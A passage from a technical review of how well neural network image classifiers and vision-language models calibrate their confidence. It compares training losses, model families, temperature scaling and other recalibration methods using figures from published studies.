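where γ is a number chosen in advance, and γ = 0 gives the ordinary NLL. Lin and colleagues had introduced it for detecting objects in images. Mukhoti and colleagues showed that, for each image, focal loss pulls on the network's weights in the same direction as NLL but with a different strength. At γ = 2, their formula gives about 3% of the usual strength for an image at p = 0.9, and 122% for one at p = 0.1. They also proved that the loss contains an implicit reward for entropy, which makes it a relative of the entropy penalty. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, test NLL stayed low to the end of training, and the last layer's weights ended up smaller than with NLL.

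But focal loss is not a proper loss in general, as Mukhoti and colleagues note. If photographs show a dog 80% of the time and a wolf 20% of the time, and the two look the same, a predicted probability of 0.80 for "dog" minimises the expected NLL. With focal loss at γ = 2, the minimum is at about 0.63. The method counters overconfidence with a bias towards underconfidence, and how well the two cancel depends on the data.

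It is also possible to put calibration into the loss directly. ECE itself is unsuitable because its bins have hard edges: a small change in a confidence usually leaves the image in the same bin, and at an edge the image jumps to the next one. Gradient-based training needs quantities that change smoothly. Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021), therefore let each image belong partly to several bins, with most weight on the nearest, and added the resulting "soft-binned ECE" to the usual loss. They also tested a softened version of AvUC, a loss that favours certainty on right answers and uncertainty on wrong ones, and an earlier smooth substitute for calibration error, MMCE. Their results for a 28-layer residual network were as follows:

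| Training loss | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 95.5% | 5.59% | 78.7% | 9.10% |
| NLL + MMCE | 95.0% | 1.55% | 77.2% | 4.77% |
| Focal loss | 95.0% | 5.45% | 78.3% | 4.66% |
| Focal loss + soft-binned ECE | 95.1% | 1.19% | 78.6% | 2.30% |
| Focal loss + soft AvUC | 94.4% | 1.58% | 78.1% | 1.57% |

(Karandikar and colleagues computed ECE with squared gaps and equally filled bins, so these values are not comparable with those of Guo and colleagues.)

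Focal loss on its own roughly halved the ECE on CIFAR-100, where it left the network underconfident, and barely changed it on CIFAR-10. Adding a calibration term lowered the ECE on both datasets but reduced accuracy by 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. On ImageNet, adding soft AvUC to NLL lowered the ECE from 3.81% to 2.26% and accuracy from 75.8% to 75.6%. Adding soft-binned ECE instead improved calibration less and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Karandikar and colleagues preferred runs whose accuracy stayed within 1% of the best, so the small losses partly reflect their selection. Still, a team competing over half a point on a leaderboard would have noticed them. Temperature scaling doesn't reduce accuracy, and in tests by Guo and colleagues it lowered ResNet-110's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 1.26%.

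### When minimising a proper loss does give calibration

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) points out that minimising NLL does not guarantee calibration when the model cannot represent the true probabilities. Blaming NLL for poor calibration seems odd because it is a proper scoring rule, which rewards true probabilities, and many practitioners have inferred from this that minimising it produces calibrated models.

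They give an example with logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve. There is one input, x, and the two classes are equally common. In class 0, x is spread evenly from −3 to 1, and in class 1 from −1 to 3. The classes overlap between −1 and 1, so the true probability of class 1 is 0.5 throughout that region. The curve with the lowest NLL rises steadily there and gives roughly 0.79 at x = 0.9. The model could instead predict 0.5 for every x, which would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher NLL.

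So a low loss is not sufficient. The condition that Błasiok and colleagues identify is that no simple adjustment of the finished predictions would lower the loss much further. They consider adjustments that map each predicted probability to a new one, where the amount added or subtracted changes only gradually with the prediction. The largest reduction in expected squared loss from such an adjustment is the post-processing gap. For two classes they prove that

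(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error)

The smooth calibration error is similar to ECE but doesn't use bins. It measures how strongly the prediction errors correlate with any gradually changing function of the prediction. If no adjustment can lower the squared loss by more than 0.0025, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.05. The inequality also works in the other direction, so an easy adjustment can always improve a badly calibrated model. A similar result holds for NLL, with adjustments to the logits.

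Deep networks can represent such adjustments with a few additional layers, but logistic regression cannot. Błasiok and colleagues therefore suggest that a well-trained network will already have made the easy improvements. They present this argument as a heuristic because their theorems do not describe which solutions training finds.

Błasiok and colleagues argue that the networks of 2017 were poorly calibrated because training lowers the loss on the training images, while calibration depends on the loss on new images. In the earlier two-class example, dividing the inflated logits by 3.14 would cut the test NLL from 0.69 to 0.33. The same division would raise the training loss from 0.001 to 0.105, so training will not shrink the logits this way. When the training set is small enough for the network to fit perfectly, the training loss falls far below the test loss. The two stay close together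 when the training set is very large, which Błasiok and colleagues think is why many later networks are well calibrated.

### Size or overfitting

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tested this idea by experiment. They split the calibration error on new images into two parts:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

Carrell and colleagues found that training ECE was close to zero in nearly all the networks they trained with NLL, even those that still made many mistakes on their training images. The difference between test and training ECE was also no larger than the difference between test and training error. Together these observations imply that a network that does about as well on new images as on its training images will be well calibrated. They don't claim that either observation holds universally.

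Their most telling experiment varied the supply of data while keeping the network the same. They trained a small vision transformer to tell cars from trucks, using a collection of millions of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. One run repeated the same 10,000 images 100 times. Early in that run, test ECE was below 5% although test error was above 20%. As the network began to memorise the images, test error continued to fall, but test ECE climbed until it was close to test error. The other run used new images instead of repeats, and test ECE stayed low throughout. ResNets, AlexNet, DenseNets and other designs, all trained on repeated images, also stayed within the limit set by the difference in error.

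This is strong evidence against the idea that large networks are inherently overconfident. It counts less against Guo and colleagues, who named weak regularization as well as size and also described overfitting to NLL. They used the same 45,000 training images in every test of depth and width, so the larger networks were also better able to memorise the images, and the tests could not show whether size itself or memorisation caused the overconfidence. Carrell and colleagues could separate the two because they had enough images to train without repeating any, but the images were small and synthetic, and came from at most ten classes.

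Batch normalization is harder to explain this way. It made the six-layer network slightly more accurate on new images but worse calibrated. That would follow if it also helped the network fit its training images more closely, but Guo and colleagues found it hard to pinpoint how batch normalization affects the final predictions.

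## The view that better models also report better confidence

Guo and colleagues based their warning on networks from 2017 and earlier. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021), a Google study of a much larger set, reached almost the opposite conclusion. It measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families, where a family is one design in several sizes. The most accurate recent models were also among the best calibrated, although their designers had concentrated on accuracy. If this holds in general, better models will report better confidence without separate work on calibration, and the emphasis on accuracy did little lasting harm.

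### Comparing families of models

Three families of models did well on ordinary ImageNet photographs. BiT models are residual networks, and ViT models are the original vision transformers. MLP-Mixer also works on image patches, but unlike a transformer, it combines them using weights that stay fixed after training. All three were pretrained on a large labelled collection and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on ImageNet. They made fewer mistakes and had lower ECE than AlexNet or the networks that Guo and colleagues had tested.

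The differences between families became clearer after temperature scaling, which corrects general overconfidence or underconfidence. At any given accuracy, ViT models were better calibrated than BiT models, and BiT models were better calibrated than SimCLR models, which are residual networks first trained on unlabeled images. Size could not explain ViT's advantage over BiT, because no BiT model of any size matched the ViT models on both accuracy and calibration.

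Within most families, the larger models had a slightly higher ECE and a clearly lower error rate. One vision transformer had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, compared with 19.4% and 0.010 for a smaller one. Whether ECE rises or falls with model size depends on how many bins are used to calculate it. Guo and colleagues had also found that larger networks of the same design were worse calibrated, so the two groups agree on this point but disagree about what happens from one generation of designs to the next.

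The newer models had often trained on far more images, which might have explained their better calibration. Minderer and colleagues therefore compared copies of the same residual networks after pretraining on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. The extra data improved accuracy, but the ECE after temperature scaling showed no steady trend. It was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 for a 50-layer network, and 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236 for a wider network with 101 layers. Because these copies also differed in training time, the researchers varied the amount of data again while keeping the number of training steps constant, and found no significant effect on calibration. Longer pretraining made the models more accurate and somewhat worse calibrated.

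The three nearly identical ECE values are weak evidence against Błasiok and colleagues' view that very large training sets explain why many later networks are well calibrated, because all the copies went on to train on the same ImageNet photographs. Temperature scaling would also have corrected any uniform inflation of their logits.

Size and pretraining did not fully explain the differences between families, so Minderer and colleagues speculated that architecture might also matter. The two best-calibrated families, ViT and MLP-Mixer, don't use convolutions and so have less of a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels matter most to each other. But developers also trained the families differently, which could explain some or all of the remaining differences.

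*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) weakens the case that architecture explains differences in calibration. It found that ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, was better calibrated on ImageNet than a vision transformer when both were trained on labelled images. The paper suggests that training data and objectives may matter more than architecture.

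Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 ready-made ImageNet classifiers. Across all of them, ECE had almost no correlation with accuracy or size. Within a single family the correlation tended to be strong, but its direction varied. ECE got worse as models grew larger and more accurate in DLA, a family of convolutional networks, but improved in XCiT, a family of transformers. These results don't fit a general rule that accuracy either harms or improves calibration.

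The best results in that study came from vision transformers trained in certain ways. Other vision transformers did less well, even with similar amounts of training data. One small vision transformer had an ECE of 0.0054, and some models with no pretraining were excellent at ranking. Galil and colleagues could not identify what the successful training methods had in common, but they found that distillation improved ECE and ranking more than any other training method they examined. They compared pairs of networks that had the same architecture and differed only in training method, so the gain must come from training.

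The findings conflict even for CLIP, which learns to match images with text and can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* reports that CLIP models were overconfident and had a higher ECE than models trained on labels. Galil and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated. Their best version, to which they had added a final layer, had an ECE of 1.3%, lower than that of 96% of the models they tested. A low ECE for one version of a model evidently doesn't mean that related versions will have one too.

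### Whether accuracy is worth more than calibration

Within a model family, a user may still have to choose between a larger model that is more accurate and a smaller one that is slightly better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues studied this choice in selective classification, where a classifier abstains when its confidence is low. Each abstention has a fixed cost, such as a doctor's time, and each wrong answer costs more. Of the two BiT models they compared, the larger had an error rate 0.08 lower and the smaller had an ECE 0.009 lower. At abstention rates up to 70%, the larger model had a lower total cost for every ratio of the two costs they tried. They found the same in the other families they studied, and concluded that for these families and this kind of cost, one should always choose the most accurate model available.

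The result follows largely from how they set up the comparison:

cost per image = a × (cost of abstaining) + w × (cost of a wrong answer)

Here a is the share of images on which the classifier abstains, and w is the share it answers wrongly. Both models abstain equally often, so their penalty for abstaining is the same, and the model with the smaller w has the lower total penalty whatever the individual penalties are. Suppose both abstain on 20% of images, with a penalty of 1 for an abstention and 10 for a wrong answer. If the larger model answers 5% of all images wrongly and the smaller one 9%, their average penalties per image are 0.7 and 1.1.

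The value of w depends on accuracy and ranking but hardly on calibration, because abstaining on a fixed share of images requires only ranking. Minderer and colleagues also compared two models, one with an error rate lower by 0.03 and the other with an ECE lower by 0.03. The more accurate model again did better in most practical settings, as expected from the formula.

Calibration matters when the user sets the confidence cut-off by weighing the loss from a wrong answer against the loss from abstaining, instead of fixing how often to abstain. If a wrong answer carries ten times the loss of an abstention, the classifier should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below one in ten, which means at a confidence above 0.9. Suppose answers at 0.95 confidence are right only 80% of the time. Their average loss is then 0.2 × 10 = 2, twice that of abstaining. A difference of 0.009 in ECE will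 rarely do this much harm, so the advice is sound for the two BiT models. It would be risky for the ResNet-110 that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, which had an ECE of 0.165 before any correction.

The advice also assumes that every mistake is equally harmful and that the user can run the larger model, which in the BiT comparison has about 37 times as many parameters as the smaller one. Minderer and colleagues acknowledge that these factors are more complex in practice and may give different results.

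The more accurate model must also rank its answers by confidence well enough, and Galil and colleagues describe a case in which it doesn't. EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate on ImageNet than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM. But if a user requires more than 95% of the given answers to be right, EfficientNet-V2-XL cannot meet the requirement however few images it answers, because too many of its mistakes have high confidence. ViT-B/32-SAM meets it whenever it answers fewer than half of the images. A clinic with this requirement would have to choose the less accurate of the two models.

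Checking ECE alone would not protect the clinic either. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) found that several models had low calibration error but were severely overconfident when wrong. It recommends testing both a model's calibration and how well its confidence detects mistakes.

### Newer models with too little confidence

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) checked whether accuracy and calibration had kept improving together. It compared three older ImageNet classifiers (a ResNet, a ViT and a Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). BEiT and EVA are transformers first trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The newer models were more accurate but had a higher ECE. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the images, with an ECE of 0.094, while the ViT was right on 81.8%, with an ECE of 0.038.

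The newer models were underconfident, whereas Guo and colleagues had found overconfidence. If ConvNeXt is underconfident in every bin, its average confidence is about 77%, nine points below its accuracy. Hekler and colleagues suggest that this may be preferable to overconfidence in medicine. It is the safer error, but it can still waste doctors' time. For example, if a clinic refers every scan with confidence below 0.9 to a doctor, and answers at 0.85 are right 95% of the time, many of those scans did not need a doctor's review.

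Hekler and colleagues describe a growing trade-off in which gains in accuracy often come at the expense of calibration. Their own figures after temperature scaling tell against a deep trade-off. ConvNeXt's ECE fell to 0.016 and the ViT's to 0.021, so ConvNeXt then had both the higher accuracy and the lower calibration error. A developer who applies this correction gives up no accuracy. The trade-off is real only for someone who uses the confidence exactly as the network outputs it. (The correction is less dependable once the images change, and the Swin Transformer barely responded to it even on familiar ones.)

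The underconfidence more likely comes from how developers train the newer models. ConvNeXt is convolutional while BEiT and EVA are transformers, yet all three are underconfident, so the type of layer can't be the whole cause. Pretraining on more images isn't enough to explain it either, because the older ViT was also trained on the enlarged version of ImageNet and wasn't underconfident.

Hekler and colleagues name data augmentation and regularization among the possible causes, and some of these techniques are known to lower confidence. Mixup, for example, blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions:

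new image = λ × image A + (1 − λ) × image B

When mixup blends an image of a dog with one of a wolf at λ = 0.7, the target is 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "wolf". CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another and also divides the target between their classes. *On Mixup Training* (2019) found that mixup and label smoothing both reduced overconfidence, with mixup generally doing best.

The same techniques can also make a network underconfident. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) explains that most photographs in standard benchmarks have one clear answer, so training targets that split probability between classes teach a network to be less confident even when it is right. In its experiments with deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, strong label smoothing made the ECE worse because averaging several networks added to the underconfidence each already had. A team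 that combines several such techniques to improve accuracy could therefore end up with an underconfident model without ever having checked its confidence.

Nobody has yet shown that this happened to ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. Hekler and colleagues tested only six models and say they did not separate the effects of architecture, pretraining data and regularization. Separating them would require training the same network many times at large scale, changing one element at a time.

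### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues also tested whether results from ImageNet apply to medical images. They used four collections:

| Images | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | Benign or malignant |
| Chest X-rays of children | 5,586 | Pneumonia or not |
| Photographs of skin lesions | 10,015 | Seven types of lesion |
| Cross-sectional scans of the retina | 109,309 | Four diagnoses |

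They took a ResNet, a ViT, a ConvNeXt and a BEiT pretrained on ImageNet, and replaced the last layer of each to fit the new classes. They first trained only this layer, then the whole network, with smaller steps for the early layers.

ResNet and ConvNeXt, the two convolutional networks, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four collections. Minderer and colleagues had found the opposite pattern and inferred that networks without convolutions had an advantage. A hospital that chose a vision transformer because of its calibration on ImageNet would have done better with a convolutional network on any of these tasks.

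Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks have an advantage here because diagnosis often depends on local texture and edges, and because the way transformers cut images into patches may transfer poorly to medical images, but they did not test these explanations. Transformers may also need more fine-tuning data than the smaller collections provide, although that would not explain the result for the retinal scans, which number over 100,000. The evidence comes from four networks, and the breast collection is so small that its ECE values must be imprecise. But the result was the same for all four types of image, so chance is a less likely explanation.

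Fine-tuning results also support the idea that training matters more than architecture. ConvNeXt and BEiT lost the unusual behaviour they had shown on corrupted ImageNet photographs after they were fine-tuned on skin images, although only the last layer of their architecture had changed. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the behaviour came from how the models were trained, especially from extensive pretraining on similar images.

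### Models that answer in words

General vision-language models can also label images, taking an image and a written instruction and answering in text. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) tested five of them, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, on ImageNet and compared their accuracy with that of specialised classifiers. Researchers can gauge such a model's confidence from the probabilities it computed while writing its answer, or by asking it to state a percentage. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly examined a single kind of confidence or a narrow range of settings.

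The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a softmax probability for each possible next token. Suppose it writes "golden retriever" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Their ordinary average is 0.75, and their geometric mean, the square root of 0.9 × 0.6, is 0.73. Researchers use either one as a confidence score, but neither is the probability that the label is right. If a model divides its probability between "dog" and "puppy", each word gets a low probability even though either would be correct.

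These probabilities can be useless. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) asked 2,000 questions about photographs to a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, compressed to run on smaller machines. Its mean confidence was 0.999, but only 55.6% of its answers were right, giving an ECE of 0.443. Every answer fell in the highest confidence bin, so no practical cut-off could have separated the wrong answers from the right ones.

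The questions covered more than naming the object in a picture, so the figures do not directly measure image classification. Erol also warns that token probabilities can approach 1 just because the expected answers are short. Longer answers can lower confidence. A much smaller model's confidence was far too low when it wrote captions, partly because a long caption contains more improbable words.

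Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested image classification itself. Qwen2-VL-2B, another small model, had to choose the right name from four for each of 100 photographs of food. It got 99 right, and its stated confidence averaged about 0.9. Ferdous then degraded the photographs in several ways, and strong glare reduced accuracy to 87%. The probability that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. The same measure was 0.91 for the token probabilities of those answers.

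Ferdous concludes that token probabilities are the better signal for deciding when to pass an image to a person. The glare result supports this, but it is based on 13 mistakes, and the comparison on undamaged photographs is based on one. Neither signal was much use in very dark photographs. Accuracy fell to 22%, while the stated confidence was still 0.87 and the average token probability had dropped by less than 0.06. The other model in the study, SmolVLM, usually gave no percentage when asked for one.

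Larger models state more useful confidence percentages in some cases. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models for their confidence on several sets of visual questions. The results below are for difficult questions about images from many academic subjects.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.7% | 0.496 | 88% |
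| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 97% |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 95% |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 86% |
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 78% |

The last column is the highest average confidence consistent with the model's accuracy and ECE, and it equals the average confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin. Most of these models were overconfident across a wide range. Across the first four, accuracy rises from 39% to 70% and ECE falls by half, but average confidence probably stays near 90% or above. Their calibration improves mainly because accuracy gets closer to a confidence that is always high. This is a weak form of the claim that better models report better confidence, since a user still could not use the reported confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones.

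The low ECE of o3 can't come from accuracy alone, because its average confidence was at most 78%. o4-mini was also better calibrated than o1, despite being slightly less accurate. Xuan and colleagues note that o3 and o4-mini can work with the image during their intermediate reasoning, and think this improves the models' estimates. Both models come from OpenAI and may differ from the others in further ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

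Even a well-calibrated confidence percentage may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the written reasoning that Qwen3-VL-8B produces before answering, and measured how much the model's stated confidence changed. In about 64% to 73% of cases, its confidence in its reading of the image hardly changed. The same was true in about 70% to 79% of cases for a version trained further to improve its calibration.

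## The view that correcting confidence after training is enough

Many researchers think poor calibration can be repaired in a trained classifier, whatever caused it. Recalibration compares the classifier's probabilities with the correct labels of images it has not trained on, then fits a rule for adjusting its later probabilities. Guo and colleagues reported that deep networks are overconfident, and in the same paper they proposed a remedy with a single adjustable number. It worked so well that many people now consider the problem solved, at least for images like those used to fit the rule.

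### Temperature scaling

A developer sets aside some labelled images, runs the trained network on them and records the logits. She then looks for the number T, called the temperature, that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) when she divides all the logits by T before applying softmax. The program then divides the logits of every new image by the same T.

For a photograph with logits of 4 for dog, 2 for wolf and 0 for fox, the probabilities depend on T as follows:

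| T | Logits after division | Dog | Wolf | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and a very high one brings all three probabilities close to a third. A temperature below 1 raises the confidence, so the same method can correct an underconfident network such as ConvNeXt. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the classes, so the predicted label stays the same.

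Suppose a two-class network separates its logits by 4 on every image, which gives a confidence of 0.98, but is right on only 88% of the held-out images. Its NLL is 0.50 at T = 1, 0.37 at T = 2 and 0.39 at T = 3. The best temperature is about 2, which lowers the confidence to 0.88. The temperature must be fitted on images the network was not trained on. The network may be right on nearly all of its training images, so a temperature fitted to those would leave its confidence too high on new ones.

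With three or more classes, a new temperature can change which of two images has the higher confidence. At T = 1, an image with logits (3, 0, 0) has a confidence of 0.91, and one with logits (2, 0, −10) has a confidence of 0.88. At T = 2, their confidences are 0.69 and 0.73. A clinic that refers its least confident scans to a doctor might therefore refer different scans after the correction.

Guo and colleagues fitted T in a fraction of a second, using 5,000 held-out images for the CIFAR networks and 25,000 for ImageNet. Besides the large improvement for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, the correction reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of ResNet-152 on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. They assumed that the held-out images and the images classified later come from the same source.

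### Corrections with more freedom

Temperature scaling divides the logits by one fitted number, which can't correct every kind of error. If a network gives "malignant" a probability of 0.6 on scans of which only 30% are malignant, no temperature will bring the figure down to 0.3, because dividing the logits never moves a two-class probability across one half. Platt scaling, introduced in 1999, multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another, and the addition can move the probability across one half. On six collections of tabular data, such as hospital records, Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025), in *Clustered Calibration*, found an average ECE of 0.130 before correction, 0.122 after temperature scaling and 0.026 after Platt scaling. The classifiers were sets of decision trees, not image networks.

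Vector scaling extends Platt scaling to many classes by giving each class's logit its own multiplier and constant. In matrix scaling, each new logit is a weighted sum of all the old logits plus a constant, so a high logit for "wolf" can lower the one for "dog".

Isotonic regression works on probabilities and assumes only that their order should never be reversed. Suppose four equally large groups of held-out images have "dog" probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the shares that really show dogs are 50%, 70%, 60% and 90%. Because the share falls from 70% to 60% between the second and third groups, the method merges them and gives both 0.65. The corrected probabilities are then 0.5, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.9. Histogram binning, a cruder method, replaces every probability in a bin with the share of dogs observed in that bin.

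For a task with many classes, the developer fits a separate staircase for each class and rescales the results to sum to one, which can change the predicted label. If an image has 0.50 for dog, 0.45 for wolf and 0.05 for fox, and the staircases turn these into 0.40, 0.48 and 0.05, the label changes from dog to wolf. Vector and matrix scaling can also change the label.

The ECE values that Guo and colleagues measured for residual networks on four image collections show what the extra freedom was worth:

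| Correction | Numbers fitted for K classes | Can change the label | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100) | Birds (200) | ImageNet (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | 4.60% | 16.53% | 9.19% | 5.48% |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | No | 0.83% | 1.26% | 1.85% | 1.86% |
| Vector scaling | 2K | Yes | 0.88% | 1.32% | 3.00% | 2.23% |
| Matrix scaling | K² + K | Yes | 1.00% | 25.49% | 21.13% | No result |
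| Isotonic regression | K staircases | Yes | 0.81% | 4.99% | 5.22% | 4.77% |
| Histogram binning | K sets of bins | Yes | 0.58% | 2.66% | 4.34% | 4.36% |

Matrix scaling made the ECE worse on CIFAR-100 and on the birds dataset. It has 10,100 parameters to fit from 5,000 images with 100 classes, and 40,200 to fit from 2,897 images with 200 classes, so it can fit quirks of the held-out images that don't recur in new ones. On ImageNet it would need about a million parameters, and the fitting did not converge. Vector scaling fitted nearly the same multiplier for every class, which makes it almost identical to temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration in these networks has a simple form, so a simple correction works best.

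"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" reports that temperature scaling outperformed every other method on the image tasks. This slightly overstates the result, since histogram binning had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of car photographs.

### Whether anything reliably beats one number

Researchers have proposed dozens of newer methods that they say improve on temperature scaling, mostly based on their own tests. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared many of these methods under the same conditions in *CalArena*. They collected stored predictions for nearly 2,000 model-dataset pairs, fitted each correction on one part of the data and scored it on another. Most pairs involve tabular data, and only 41 involve images.

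They ranked the methods by how much each one lowered the Brier score. A correction uses only the classifier's outputs, so it can't add information about the image. Any improvement in the Brier score must therefore come from better calibration, while a correction that blurs useful distinctions raises the score. The usual complaint that the Brier score mixes calibration with ranking therefore doesn't apply when comparing corrections of the same classifier.

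The results for images with more than two classes were as follows. Positive values are improvements, and the accuracy columns are in percentage points.

| Correction | Brier improvement, 20 pairs with 4 to 200 classes | Accuracy change | Brier improvement, 8 ImageNet models | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0 | 0.0032 | 0 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0 | 0.0042 | 0 |
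| Vector scaling | 0.048 | +0.62 | 0.0000 | −0.11 |
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.052 | +0.83 | Too slow to run | |
| Isotonic regression | 0.042 | +0.16 | −0.0146 | −1.01 |
| Plain matrix scaling | −0.101 | −4.39 | Too slow to run | |

Structured matrix scaling did best on the first set and beat about 95% of its rivals on an average pair. It fits as many parameters as plain matrix scaling but penalises large values, by an amount that depends on the number of classes and held-out images. So the failure that Guo and colleagues saw came from fitting without a penalty, and the extra parameters are useful once large values are penalised. The four researchers who built the benchmark also invented structured matrix scaling, but they have published the data and code, so others can check the ranking.

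Ensemble temperature scaling ranked first on ImageNet. It takes a weighted average of the temperature-scaled probabilities, the original probabilities and an equal probability for every class, using fitted weights. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the dog photograph at T = 2 gets 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.33, or about 0.65. The method beat nearly every rival on nearly every model, but its Brier score was only 0.001 better than that of plain temperature scaling, and a ranking by wins does not show how small that lead is.

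Histogram binning with equally filled bins lowered ImageNet accuracy by 74 percentage points. Each class makes up 0.1% of the images, and the top bin of ten holds 10% of them, so even if that bin contains every image of a class, they make up only 1% of the bin. The correction therefore replaces a probability of 0.95 with at most 0.01, and gives many other classes the same value. The ECE still improved by almost three points, which conflicts with the Brier score, and the two measures conflict in other comparisons too.

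For two-class images, including breast ultrasound and chest X-rays, Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 0.034 and temperature scaling by 0.028. This fits the argument about the added number, although the comparison covered only 13 pairs.

In *h-calibration*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a much larger gain for their own method. It sorts the predicted probabilities of all classes on all held-out images and slides a window of 200 values along the list. In each window it compares the average probability with the share of those predictions that came true, and it adjusts the correction to shrink the gaps. The correction preserves the order of the classes, so the predicted label stays the same. They tested the method against 20 earlier ones on 15 pairs of a network and an image collection, and it had the best average on all 17 measures of calibration error.

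Temperature scaling left an average of 39% of the original error on the usual expected calibration error (ECE), and h-calibration left 21%. On a version of ECE that measures each class's probability separately, temperature scaling left 76% and h-calibration left 47%. Temperature scaling is much better at correcting the top confidence than the probabilities of the other classes. For a Swin Transformer on ImageNet, it increased the error on one class-by-class measure from 0.025 to 0.037.

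Two features of the test favoured the new method. The method is trained to match averages to frequencies among similar predictions, which is close to what most of the 17 measures compute. Huang and colleagues also used one criterion to choose the form of the correction when they measured top confidence and another when they measured the other probabilities, so the best results don't all describe a single corrected classifier. They treat NLL only as a reference, arguing that it also reflects how well a classifier separates the classes. The reasoning behind CalArena is more convincing here, because all the corrections start from the same classifier. CalArena doesn't include h-calibration, so the method's lead hasn't been tested there.

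A developer who needs only the confidence of the chosen label can expect most of the benefit from temperature scaling. Across the 20 image pairs in CalArena, it lowered the ECE by 8.6 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for structured matrix scaling. Structured matrix scaling is more flexible and is worth trying when the probabilities of the other classes matter and there are at most a few hundred classes.

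### What an average can hide

A more basic objection is that even a perfect correction can leave the confidence wrong for particular groups of images. Suppose a classifier reports a confidence of 0.8 for each of 1,000 scans, 500 from a new scanner and 500 from an old one. It classifies all of the new scanner's images correctly but only 300 of the old scanner's. Overall, 80% of its answers are right, so it is calibrated at 0.8, but its accuracy is 100% on the new scanner's images and 60% on the old scanner's.

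Temperature scaling, like any other rule that uses only the classifier's outputs, must give the same probability to two scans with the same logits. A rule can separate them only if it uses other information about the images.

The grouping loss is the average squared difference between each image's own chance of a right answer and the average chance among images with the same confidence. In the example, the chances are 1.0 and 0.6 around an average of 0.8, so the loss is 0.2², or 0.04. Reporting 0.8 for every image gives a Brier score of 0.16, and reporting 1.0 and 0.6 would lower it to 0.12. The grouping loss is part of the Brier score's refinement term, so removing all the miscalibration does not change it.

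No one can directly observe the chance that the network classifies a given image correctly, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2023) estimated a lower bound on grouping loss. Their method takes images with similar confidence, groups them by the network's internal features, and compares accuracy between the groups. If the groups only partly separate the two scanners, with a three-to-one mixture in each, their accuracies are 0.9 and 0.7 and the estimate is 0.01 instead of 0.04. Small groups make the estimate too high unless it corrects for chance, which typically moves the accuracy of a 50-image group by about six points. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in modern vision networks, so the objection is not only theoretical.

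### Calibration within groups

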